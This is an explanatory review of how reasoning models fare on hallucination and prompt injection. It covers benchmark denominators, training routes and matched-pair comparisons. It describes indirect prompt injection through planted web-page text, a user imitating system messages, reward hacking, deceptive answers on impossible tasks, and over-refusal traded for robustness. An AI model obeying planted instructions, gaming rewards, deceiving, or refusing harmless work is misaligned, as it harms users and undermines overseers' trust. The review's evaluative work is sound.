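# Hallucination and Prompt Injection in Reasoning Models: Are the Failures Removed or Moved?

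## What are reasoning models, and what would it mean for a failure to move?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long deliberation, usually called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Older models could do something similar on request. A user who added "Let's think step by step" to an arithmetic problem often got the working and a better answer. Reasoning models do this without being asked because their developers give them an extra stage of training for it. OpenAI's o1 was the first, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method for a comparable model, R1, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Reasoning models differ from earlier chat models in their training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds no obvious structural difference between them.

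Even before reasoning models, language models were known to state falsehoods as fact, which is hallucination, and sometimes to obey instructions that an outsider had planted in the material they read, which is prompt injection. Wang and colleagues report that recent work does not support the hope, which they call intuitive, that deliberation would remedy these failures. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a later survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), still treats it as an open question whether fully trained reasoning models hallucinate more than other models.

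### One stream of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates them one at a time, each based on all the tokens before it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) splits a reasoning model's output into two stages. In the reasoning stage, the model generates a reasoning trace from the input and the part of the trace it has already written. In the response stage, it generates the answer from the input and the trace. Everything in the trace, true or false, therefore becomes part of the input for the answer.

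*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how system instructions, the user's question, retrieved web pages and the model's own reasoning all arrive as one continuous stream, with role labels marking the source of each part. OpenAI documents one such scheme for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It has five roles, in descending order of authority: system, developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (search results, files, the output of programs). When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher role. Within the assistant role, another label separates the reasoning trace from the answer. For example, when asked for 2 + 2, the model notes under the "analysis" label that this is simple arithmetic, then writes "2 + 2 = 4" under the "final" label. A line in the system message sets the reasoning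 effort to low, medium or high.

A gpt-oss model can call tools in the middle of its trace, so outside text can arrive while it is still reasoning. The trace also gets less safety training than the answer, and OpenAI tells developers to keep it from end users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* adds that a trace can reveal the developer's instructions. The role labels are only tokens, which a model learns to respect imperfectly, and it can mistake one role for another.

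### Three training routes

Every reasoning model starts as a model that has learned to predict text. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, distinguish three ways to turn such a model into a reasoning model: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning (RL), RL alone, and distillation alone.

The easiest method to describe is RL alone, which DeepSeek applied directly to a base model to produce R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with a trace and an answer between fixed markers. A program gave each attempt points for a correct answer and for using the markers properly. The training algorithm then subtracted the group's mean from each attempt's score and divided by the group's standard deviation. It made attempts with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts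 earn a point for correctness and everything else is equal, each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The scoring ignored the content of the trace. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, nevertheless rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The traces also grew longer without any instruction to do so, with more re-checking and a sudden increase in the word "wait".

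R1-Zero produced traces that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-domain questions. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with SFT on a few thousand readable reasoning traces, followed by RL, a second round of SFT that included non-reasoning data, and more RL. Yao and colleagues regard SFT followed by RL as the standard way to train companies' flagship models.

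Distillation skips RL and trains a smaller model to imitate reasoning traces written by a stronger one. It takes little compute, and DeepSeek's smaller R1 models were made this way. The traces provide examples of good deliberation, but no program ever checks the smaller model's own answers. The training route affects how much a model hallucinates, so "reasoning model" is a rather coarse category for some comparisons.

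RL mostly rewards answers in mathematics and code because a simple program can check them, either by comparing a number with the known solution or by running the code against test cases. No such program can check an essay. DeepSeek trained other models to judge answers to general questions, but did not use them for reasoning tasks because learned judges invite reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. In R1's last RL stage, the judges' preference scores were used only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. A program could also check answers to short factual questions, but Yao and colleagues describe this training as mainly mathematics, logic and coding. Any improvement in recalling facts such as birthdays, or in resisting planted instructions, would therefore largely have to come as a side effect.

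### The two failures, and their neighbours

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July (or 7 March, depending on how the date is read), 15 June and 1 January.

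Two things went wrong there. The dates were false, which is factual error, and the model gave a date at all when "I don't know" was available, which is failure to abstain. These can vary separately. Take one model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and the other 60 wrongly, and another that also gets 40 right but gives 10 wrong answers and abstains on 50. Their accuracy is identical. The second model has learned no additional facts, yet it tells its users a sixth as many falsehoods. (Published hallucination rates also differ in whether the abstentions count in the denominator.)

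*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes a harmless test of prompt injection. The model gets a factual question and a web page that contains the answer, but someone has added text to the page telling the model to output a certain word instead. If the model outputs the word, the injection has worked. This is indirect prompt injection, because it comes through material the model reads. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reserves "direct" for cases where the user types the injection, for instance to make a translation service do something else.

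People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often enough that Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, published a post insisting on the difference. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its own content rules. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the page or email. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a conflict between the user and the system message, and an injection as a conflict between a tool's output and the user. Wallace and colleagues distinguish the two a little differently, because a jailbreak targets behaviour instilled by training and often contradicts no instruction in the conversation. The categories also overlap, as when a user imitates a system message to get round a policy, which Ye and colleagues count as prompt injection.

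The separation is still useful for measurement. Zaremba and colleagues found that human graders often disagree about whether a response to a misuse request is harmful, but their human graders and automated grader always agreed on whether the model had output the planted word.

### Why deliberation looked like a remedy

The argument that reasoning reduces hallucination is that a model can check its answer before giving it. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, partly because a model may receive the word as chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than individual letters. R1 spells out the word in its trace, counts letter by letter, and gets the correct answer, 1. Similarly, a model might recall a date from someone's life, compare it with other things it has learned about that person, and drop the date if they conflict.

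The analogy does not hold for birthdays, which Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts because no pattern determines them. If a date is missing from the training data, a model cannot derive it by reasoning. Reasoning could still help if the trace identifies the lack of support for the date and ends in "I don't know". But that is a different skill from counting letters, and training that rewards only correct answers does not reward it.

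For planted instructions, Zaremba and colleagues list what a model needs in order to respond safely:

- it can separate its input into parts, so as to tell data from instructions;
- rules exist for what to allow and how to settle conflicts;
- the model has those rules available, in its input or from training;
- it can apply them to the case at hand, including cases unlike anything in training.

They claim that extra deliberation helps with the last item only. They compare it to giving a judge more time, which helps the judge apply the law more reliably, though someone else still has to write the law. Even so, the prospect was attractive because deliberation doesn't require developers to know the attacks beforehand. Adversarial training, the established defence, does require this because it teaches a model to withstand particular attacks.

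The weak point is the first item on the list. A model can conclude in its trace that a sentence came from a web page, and so carries no authority, only if it has kept track of where the sentence came from. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that resists an injection because it recognizes the text as tool output from one that resists because the text resembles attacks in its training data. The two look identical on a familiar attack, but the model that relies on resemblance is likely to fail on an unfamiliar one.

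### Removed, reduced, moved or traded

A better score on a familiar test is therefore compatible with several different fates for the underlying failure.

| Outcome | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The failure stops occurring | Rates near zero on new kinds of task, and against attackers who adapt to the model |
| Reduced across the board | The failure becomes rarer everywhere | The reasoning version does better on every task type and attack type, in trace and answer alike |
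| Moved to other inputs or attacks | The failure becomes rarer in one place and commoner in another | Rates fall on some tasks or attacks and rise on others, or an attack succeeds that has no counterpart without a trace |
| Moved into the trace | The answer improves and the trace gets worse | Separate scores for trace and answer go in opposite directions |
| Traded | The failure becomes rarer and some other cost rises | More refusals of harmless requests, more "I don't know" where the model could have answered correctly, or less useful answers |

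Attributing any of these to reasoning requires a matched pair, meaning two models, or two settings of one model, that differ as nearly as possible only in reasoning. Good pairs are scarce. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, can answer with or without a trace. Comparing the two settings holds nearly everything else fixed, but both use the same trained model, so the comparison shows the effect of using a trace and not the effect of reasoning training. Yao and colleagues had no practical way to run the base model that R1 was trained from, so they compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with further training of its own. A gap between R1 and V3 therefore combines the effect of reasoning training with the effects of those other differences.

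An average error rate can hide movement entirely. Suppose a model errs on 30% of questions in each of two task types, and its reasoning version errs on 10% of one type and 50% of the other. With equal numbers of questions, the average is still 30%, but a benchmark containing only the improved type would show errors falling by two thirds. Movement requires something to get worse, so if the other type had stayed at 30%, the change would be an uneven reduction instead.

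Removal is the hardest outcome to establish. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the 100 tested. Static attacks, which are fixed in advance, provide such a pool, but an adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the particular model, so the bound no longer applies.

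Wu and colleagues report a clear case of a failure moving into the trace. They gave 12 open models between 100 and 16,000 tokens for reasoning. As the traces got longer, resistance to attack held steady or improved when scored on the final answer, but declined when scored on the trace. The trace score counts offending material in the trace whatever the final answer contains, and Wu and colleagues say that such material need not be a practical risk. It becomes one when an attacker can read the trace, or when the model calls tools while reasoning and so acts before there is an answer to inspect.

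At the extremes, it is easy to remove one failure by creating another. A model that says "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, and a model that never follows instructions in less trusted text is immune to injection but nearly useless. Milder trades occur in practice. When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, it resisted many more attacks but also refused some harmless requests. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training set designed to keep models from gaining robustness by refusing too much. Training on it raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the retrained model improved on one test of excessive refusal and lost one point on another. But its win rate in chat comparisons with o1 fell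 from 0.71 to 0.66, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists these figures under "No capability regressions". The drops are small, but testing only for excessive refusals would have missed them.

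## How are hallucination rates counted, and have they fallen across generations?

Hallucination rates have not fallen steadily as language models have improved. On one of OpenAI's own tests, o3 gave false answers about twice as often as its predecessor o1. On an independent test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's rate was a little over half that of the previous OpenAI model. Such figures are hard to combine into a trend, partly because "hallucination rate" can mean at least three different fractions, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

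### Three rates from one set of answers

Take questions that have a single right answer. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. Call the shares c, w and a, which add up to 1. All three rates have the wrong answers on top, but they divide them by different things:

- all questions: w
- the questions the model attempted: w / (c + w)
- the questions the model did not get right: w / (w + a)

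Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers. The older model, o4-mini, almost never abstains, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstains on more than half of the questions.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 75% | 26% |
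| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The newer model does better on all three rates, but by very different margins. Over the whole test, it states about a third as many falsehoods as the older one, but when it does answer, it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

gpt-5-thinking-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, assuming that it and o4-mini would be about equally accurate if they answered every question. It answered 48 of every 100 questions, and got 22 right and 26 wrong. If o4-mini had answered only 48 of every 100, chosen at random, it would have got about 12 right and 36 wrong.

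A model can also lower all three rates without becoming more useful, by answering only the few questions it is surest of. The rate that divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly can rise even as wrong answers become rarer. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. If its successor gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 16, the rate rises to 24/40, or 60%, even though the successor gives fewer wrong answers.

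### From o1 to o3

OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 with a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The card included results on PersonQA, an internal test of questions about people and publicly available facts. o1 had an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.16, compared with 0.59 and 0.33 for o3, and 0.36 and 0.48 for o4-mini. Many news outlets reported that the new models hallucinated far more than o1. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, found the doubling from o1 to o3 interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He also noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test.

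OpenAI doesn't state the denominator for PersonQA's accuracy and hallucination rate, but it is probably all questions. OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", which suggests that both figures are shares of attempted questions, but then they should add up to about 1, and o1's add up to 0.63. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the SimpleQA "hallucination rate" is 0.75 for o4-mini and 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which exactly match the shares of all questions answered wrongly in the table above. The earlier card lists SimpleQA and PersonQA together under the same two headings, which suggests that the PersonQA rate is counted the same way.

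On that reading, o1 attempted 63% of the PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92%. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims as well as more false ones. This explains only part of the result, because accuracy on attempted questions also fell, from about 75% to 64%. If o3 had attempted 92% of the questions with o1's accuracy, it would have got about 23% of all questions wrong instead of 33%. More attempts therefore account for about 7 of the 17 points by which the hallucination rate rose.

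The remaining 10 points do not necessarily mean that o3 knew less. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It may have done equally well on the questions o1 attempted, then guessed on the extra 29 and got 41% of them right. Or it may have missed some questions that o1 got right and correctly answered others that o1 did not. OpenAI published only totals, which fit both explanations, and said that more research was needed to understand the cause.

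Which of the new models did worse depends on the denominator. Out of all questions, o4-mini has the highest hallucination rate, at 48% against 33% for o3. Out of questions not answered correctly, o3 is slightly worse, at about 80% against 75% for o4-mini and 30% for o1. OpenAI expected the smaller model to do badly because small models have less world knowledge. o3, by contrast, answered more questions correctly than o1 but almost stopped abstaining.

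The PersonQA figures also don't separate reasoning models from other models. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* gives rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. In order of release, the larger models have rates of 30%, 16%, 19% and 33%. The reasoning models o1 and o3 have the lowest and highest of these rates, respectively.

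### AA-Omniscience and the 86% model

The most widely quoted hallucination rates of 2026 come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test, which has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of a type of coke, where the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

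In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. Partially correct answers count in the denominator. The October 2026 revision, *v1.1*, keeps this definition. The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which ranges from −100 to 100.

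This denominator is easy to get wrong. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but it reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%.

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. The hallucination rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained or was partially correct on the other 6%.

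The table compares it with some earlier and later models. The last column and the two entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | original | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 86% | 37% |
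| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | v1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | v1.1 | about 59% | 11% | 5% |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the official hallucination rate rose by five points while wrong answers fell by a quarter. The Decoder thought GPT-5.5 looked more like a step backward, because a good model should admit uncertainty. That is a fair criticism of how the model handles questions it can't answer correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers across the whole test because it answered more questions correctly.

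Claude 4.5 Haiku shows the reverse. Jackson and colleagues count it among the more reliable models because it usually abstains when it lacks the answer. But leaving aside partially correct answers, about 58% of the answers it did give were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5. In an even more extreme case, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning, as having the lowest hallucination rate on the test in August 2026, at 1%. A model with very little knowledge can get such a rate by almost never guessing.

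The September 2026 result for GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of progress. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 51% for Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. Because Astra answered more questions correctly and hallucinated on a much smaller share of the rest, it must have given about half as many wrong answers in total, and it did not achieve this by withholding answers it knew. Before Astra, the rate had risen across OpenAI's flagship models, from 81% to 86% to 92%.

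Anthropic's models had just moved in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points of net score over Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. The 50% figure is uncertain, because in August Artificial Analysis listed Opus 5 at maximum effort with 61% accuracy and a net score of 37, which implies that it answered 24% of questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of about 62%.

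Version 1.1 of the test then removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. Artificial Analysis warns that the drop comes from the change in questions, not from worse models. The hallucination rate should change less. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, deleting 20 questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 50%.

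At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Opus 5.5's net score and accuracy ranking imply that it was wrong on at most about 18% of the questions. Carbon gives false answers to only about 5% of the questions, and falls short of 100 mainly because it abstains or gives partial answers on more than a third of them. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate, 4% against Carbon's 11%. These figures don't quite match Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate and takes its 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recall.

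Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable answers about 9 more questions in 100 correctly than Carbon, and about 17 more incorrectly. The net score deducts a full point for each wrong answer, which puts Carbon ahead. Fable would lead if the deduction were less than about half a point. Half a point may be plenty for a brainstorming tool, but even a full point is surely too little for looking up drug doses. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index v5 gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoidance of hallucination 5%.

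### What developers claim for their own models

Questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience call for a date, a name or a number. Most people ask chatbots for longer answers, which contain many claims, so developers also count errors per claim or per response. These two rates can differ widely. If one claim in a 50-claim answer is false, the error rate per claim is 2%, but the whole answer counts as a failure in the share of responses containing an error.

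In August 2025, OpenAI used both to compare gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with o3. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's share of claims containing an error was 65% smaller, and that 78% fewer of its responses contained a major error. On public sets of prompts asking for biographies or detailed explanations, it made over 80% fewer factual errors. On SimpleQA without web access, wrong answers fell from 46% to 40% of all questions, a reduction of only 13%. These results, all from OpenAI's tests of its own models, show improvements ranging from 13% to more than 80%, depending on the task and the measure.

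OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model it released in September 2026, makes about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*. That figure doesn't show how often the model abstained.

Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, answered 12.1% of questions wrongly on a multilingual factual test, the lowest share among the models compared, and "Unsure" on 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations* in hugobowne's guide to Anthropic's system card. The 12.1% is impressive, but the model declined to answer more than half the test. If all its remaining answers were correct, it got 32.7% of the questions right, and about 27% of the answers it committed to were wrong.

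### Invented software packages

Programmers usually install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it sometimes names a package that does not exist. This kind of hallucination is easy to measure because a registry either contains a name or doesn't.

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 this way. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, while open-source models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected almost 200,000 responses. These models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with the commercial ones, but the best of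 the five did no better than GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Invented, out of package mentions | Responses with an invented package, out of all responses | Refusals | Responses with an invented package, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.71% |
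| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.14% |

GPT-5.4-mini is last in the first column and first in the second. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and a response without code cannot name an invented package. It falls to third when the refusals are left out (the last column, calculated by dividing Churilov's figures). That ranking may still be too high or too low, because the prompts it accepted may not be typical of the whole set. Its lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 in the second column is also not statistically significant.

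The overall rate barely changed between 2024 and 2026, but the errors shifted between languages. Spracklen and colleagues had found a higher rate in JavaScript than in Python. In 2026 every model had a higher rate in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points of package mentions. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's less regular ones, but did not test this.

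Invented package names are a security risk because anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker puts malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, a developer who trusts the model's suggestion will install it. In this attack, known as slopsquatting, the attacker queries models to find such names but needs no contact with the developer or the model's provider. The attack works because the same names recur, and all five models invented the same 104. Of 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 were on a registry about six months later. The intentions of most registrants are unknown, since researchers and defenders also reserve names, but at least one registration carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A rate of 4% therefore understates the danger in one respect, because a single invented name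 can reach the users of several companies' models.

The matching 3.6% figures make the comparison with 2024 look more exact than it is. Churilov first checked names against saved lists of packages, as the original study had done, and got rates from about 4.6% to 6.1%. In November 2026 he checked them against the live registries and applied stricter rules, which lowered every rate by about a fifth. Most of the corrections for Claude Haiku 4.5 involved correct code that had been counted as wrong because a package has one name in the program and another on the registry. If the 2024 figures contain the same mistake, the best 2024 model's true rate was below 3.59%, and the newer models may be slightly worse. Some other corrections affect only the newer models, because the saved lists were out of date by 2026.

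Churilov ran both Claude models without extended thinking and GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort, so the study compares generations of models rather than models with and without reasoning.

### What spoils comparisons across generations

The same model can get different scores from the same developer within months. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 got 51% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and in August it reported 46%. OpenAI says its comparison figures for models already in service come from their latest versions. gpt-5-thinking got 40% wrong, which is 11 points better than o3's April figure but only 6 points better than its August figure. A trend built by copying one number from each system card will include such differences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against this for its safety evaluations, because policies, graders and datasets change between cards. OpenAI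 also corrected Astra's scores on a medical test 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the runs. Anthropic made its test of false premises harder for Mythos Preview, so the model's 80% honesty rate on that test cannot be compared with rates in earlier cards.

A model with search tools has to find a page and read it correctly rather than recall a fact. Comparing a new model that can search with an old one that cannot would therefore credit the new model with what the search engine found. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking and o3 both with and without browsing, because ChatGPT browses by default but many developers who build on OpenAI's models do not switch browsing on. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Searching also exposes a model to planted instructions, so using it to lower the hallucination rate may raise the risk of prompt injection.

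Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, so that the model can memorize the answers. The prompts for the package study have been public since January 2025, and Churilov notes that this could make the 2026 rates look better than they are. He ran no fresh prompts to check. Artificial Analysis can check for contamination because it publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, whereas memorization would have made them higher. The company also selected its questions partly by trying them on existing models and keeping the set hard. Including questions that the models of 2025 happened to miss may make later models look somewhat better than a neutral selection would.

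Automatic graders also make errors. OpenAI checked the grader behind its 65% and 78% figures against human judgements and found that they agreed on 75% of claims. Its researchers reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. The comparison between the two models will still be distorted if the grader misses one model's typical mistakes more often than the other's. For biographies and detailed explanations, the grader was o3 itself, using a browser. If o3 tends to miss falsehoods that it would have produced itself, gpt-5-thinking's true advantage over o3 is larger than reported.

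Even a perfectly measured improvement between generations would not show what caused it. OpenAI says it made reducing hallucinations a particular focus of GPT-5's training. It also gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In a test that asked about charts but left out the images, deceptive responses fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for gpt-5-thinking. Both are reasoning models, so the presence of reasoning alone cannot explain the fall, and the special training is an obvious candidate. For Astra, OpenAI lists changes to its alignment work that range from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during RL. Better reasoning might explain part of a drop from 92% to 51% across two such models, or none of it, and isolating its effect requires a matched pair that differs only in reasoning.

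## Does reasoning make the same model hallucinate more or less?

With thinking mode on, a model usually answers more factual questions correctly. But it also gets some questions wrong that it answers correctly with thinking off, and when it doesn't know an answer, thinking often makes it less likely to say so. The effect of reasoning training is harder to determine, because the result depends partly on which model researchers choose as the baseline.

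### Two comparisons

Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning with two kinds of matched pair. In a training comparison, they test a model before and after reasoning training. In a switch comparison, they test one trained model with thinking on and off.

A switch comparison is cleaner because both settings use the same parameters, and so the same stored facts. In Qwen3, only the prompt changes. In non-thinking mode, the prompt includes an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to its answer. But the comparison can't detect any facts the model forgot during reasoning training, since they are missing in both settings.

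The two comparisons can therefore disagree. Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% before reasoning training. After training, its accuracy is 55% without a reasoning trace and 59% with one. The switch comparison shows a gain of 4 points (55% to 59%), while the training comparison shows a loss of 1 point (60% to 59%). Both are correct, but the switch comparison is the relevant one for a user choosing a setting, and the training comparison is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to train a reasoning model.

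### Results by training route

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models, grouped by how they were trained, with baselines. The models had to answer the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and 17,944 easier ones from TriviaQA from memory. Qwen3-32B, in thinking mode, graded the answers against reference answers, because text matching would reject correct answers that were worded differently. For example, one reference answer is "Abode of Peace", where most people would write "Brunei".

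The table gives the accuracy of each baseline, followed by that of the reasoning model.

| Training route | Baseline → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
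| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL alone | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL alone | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL alone | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B → R1 distillation | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B → R1 distillation | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
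| Distillation | LLaMA-3.1-8B → R1 distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Distillation | LLaMA-3.3-70B → R1 distillation | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models trained with SFT followed by RL improved on both tests. The three trained with RL alone got worse on five of their six scores, and MiMo-7B lost about two thirds of its accuracy on TriviaQA. Distillation lowered the average score across the two tests for all five models, but only LLaMA-3.1-8B's fell much, from 35.2% to 25.6%. The others lost 0.4 to 2.8 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by RL generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it.

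That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The grader could label an answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, but the tables give only the share of correct answers. R1 could therefore be more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 and still hallucinate more. Suppose V3 abstained on 30% of SimpleQA and R1 on 5%. V3 would then have given false answers to about 46% of the questions and R1 to about 67%. These abstention rates are invented, but accuracy and false answers can rise together, as o1 and o3 show. Accuracy can also fall without any increase in false answers. Some of the models trained with RL alone repeated themselves in their traces until they ran out of space and never answered.

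Another problem is that the baselines differ between the groups. For the eight models in the losing groups, the baseline is the model from which reasoning training started, so the comparison measures the effect of that training. In the winning group, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-9B are chat models rather than the starting points, and Qwen3-32B is compared with itself, with reasoning switched on and off. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B has a base model as its baseline, and its gain on SimpleQA is the smallest of the four. That gain is 0.6 points, or about 26 questions, and could easily be chance. The gains on TriviaQA are too large to be chance, given the number of questions.

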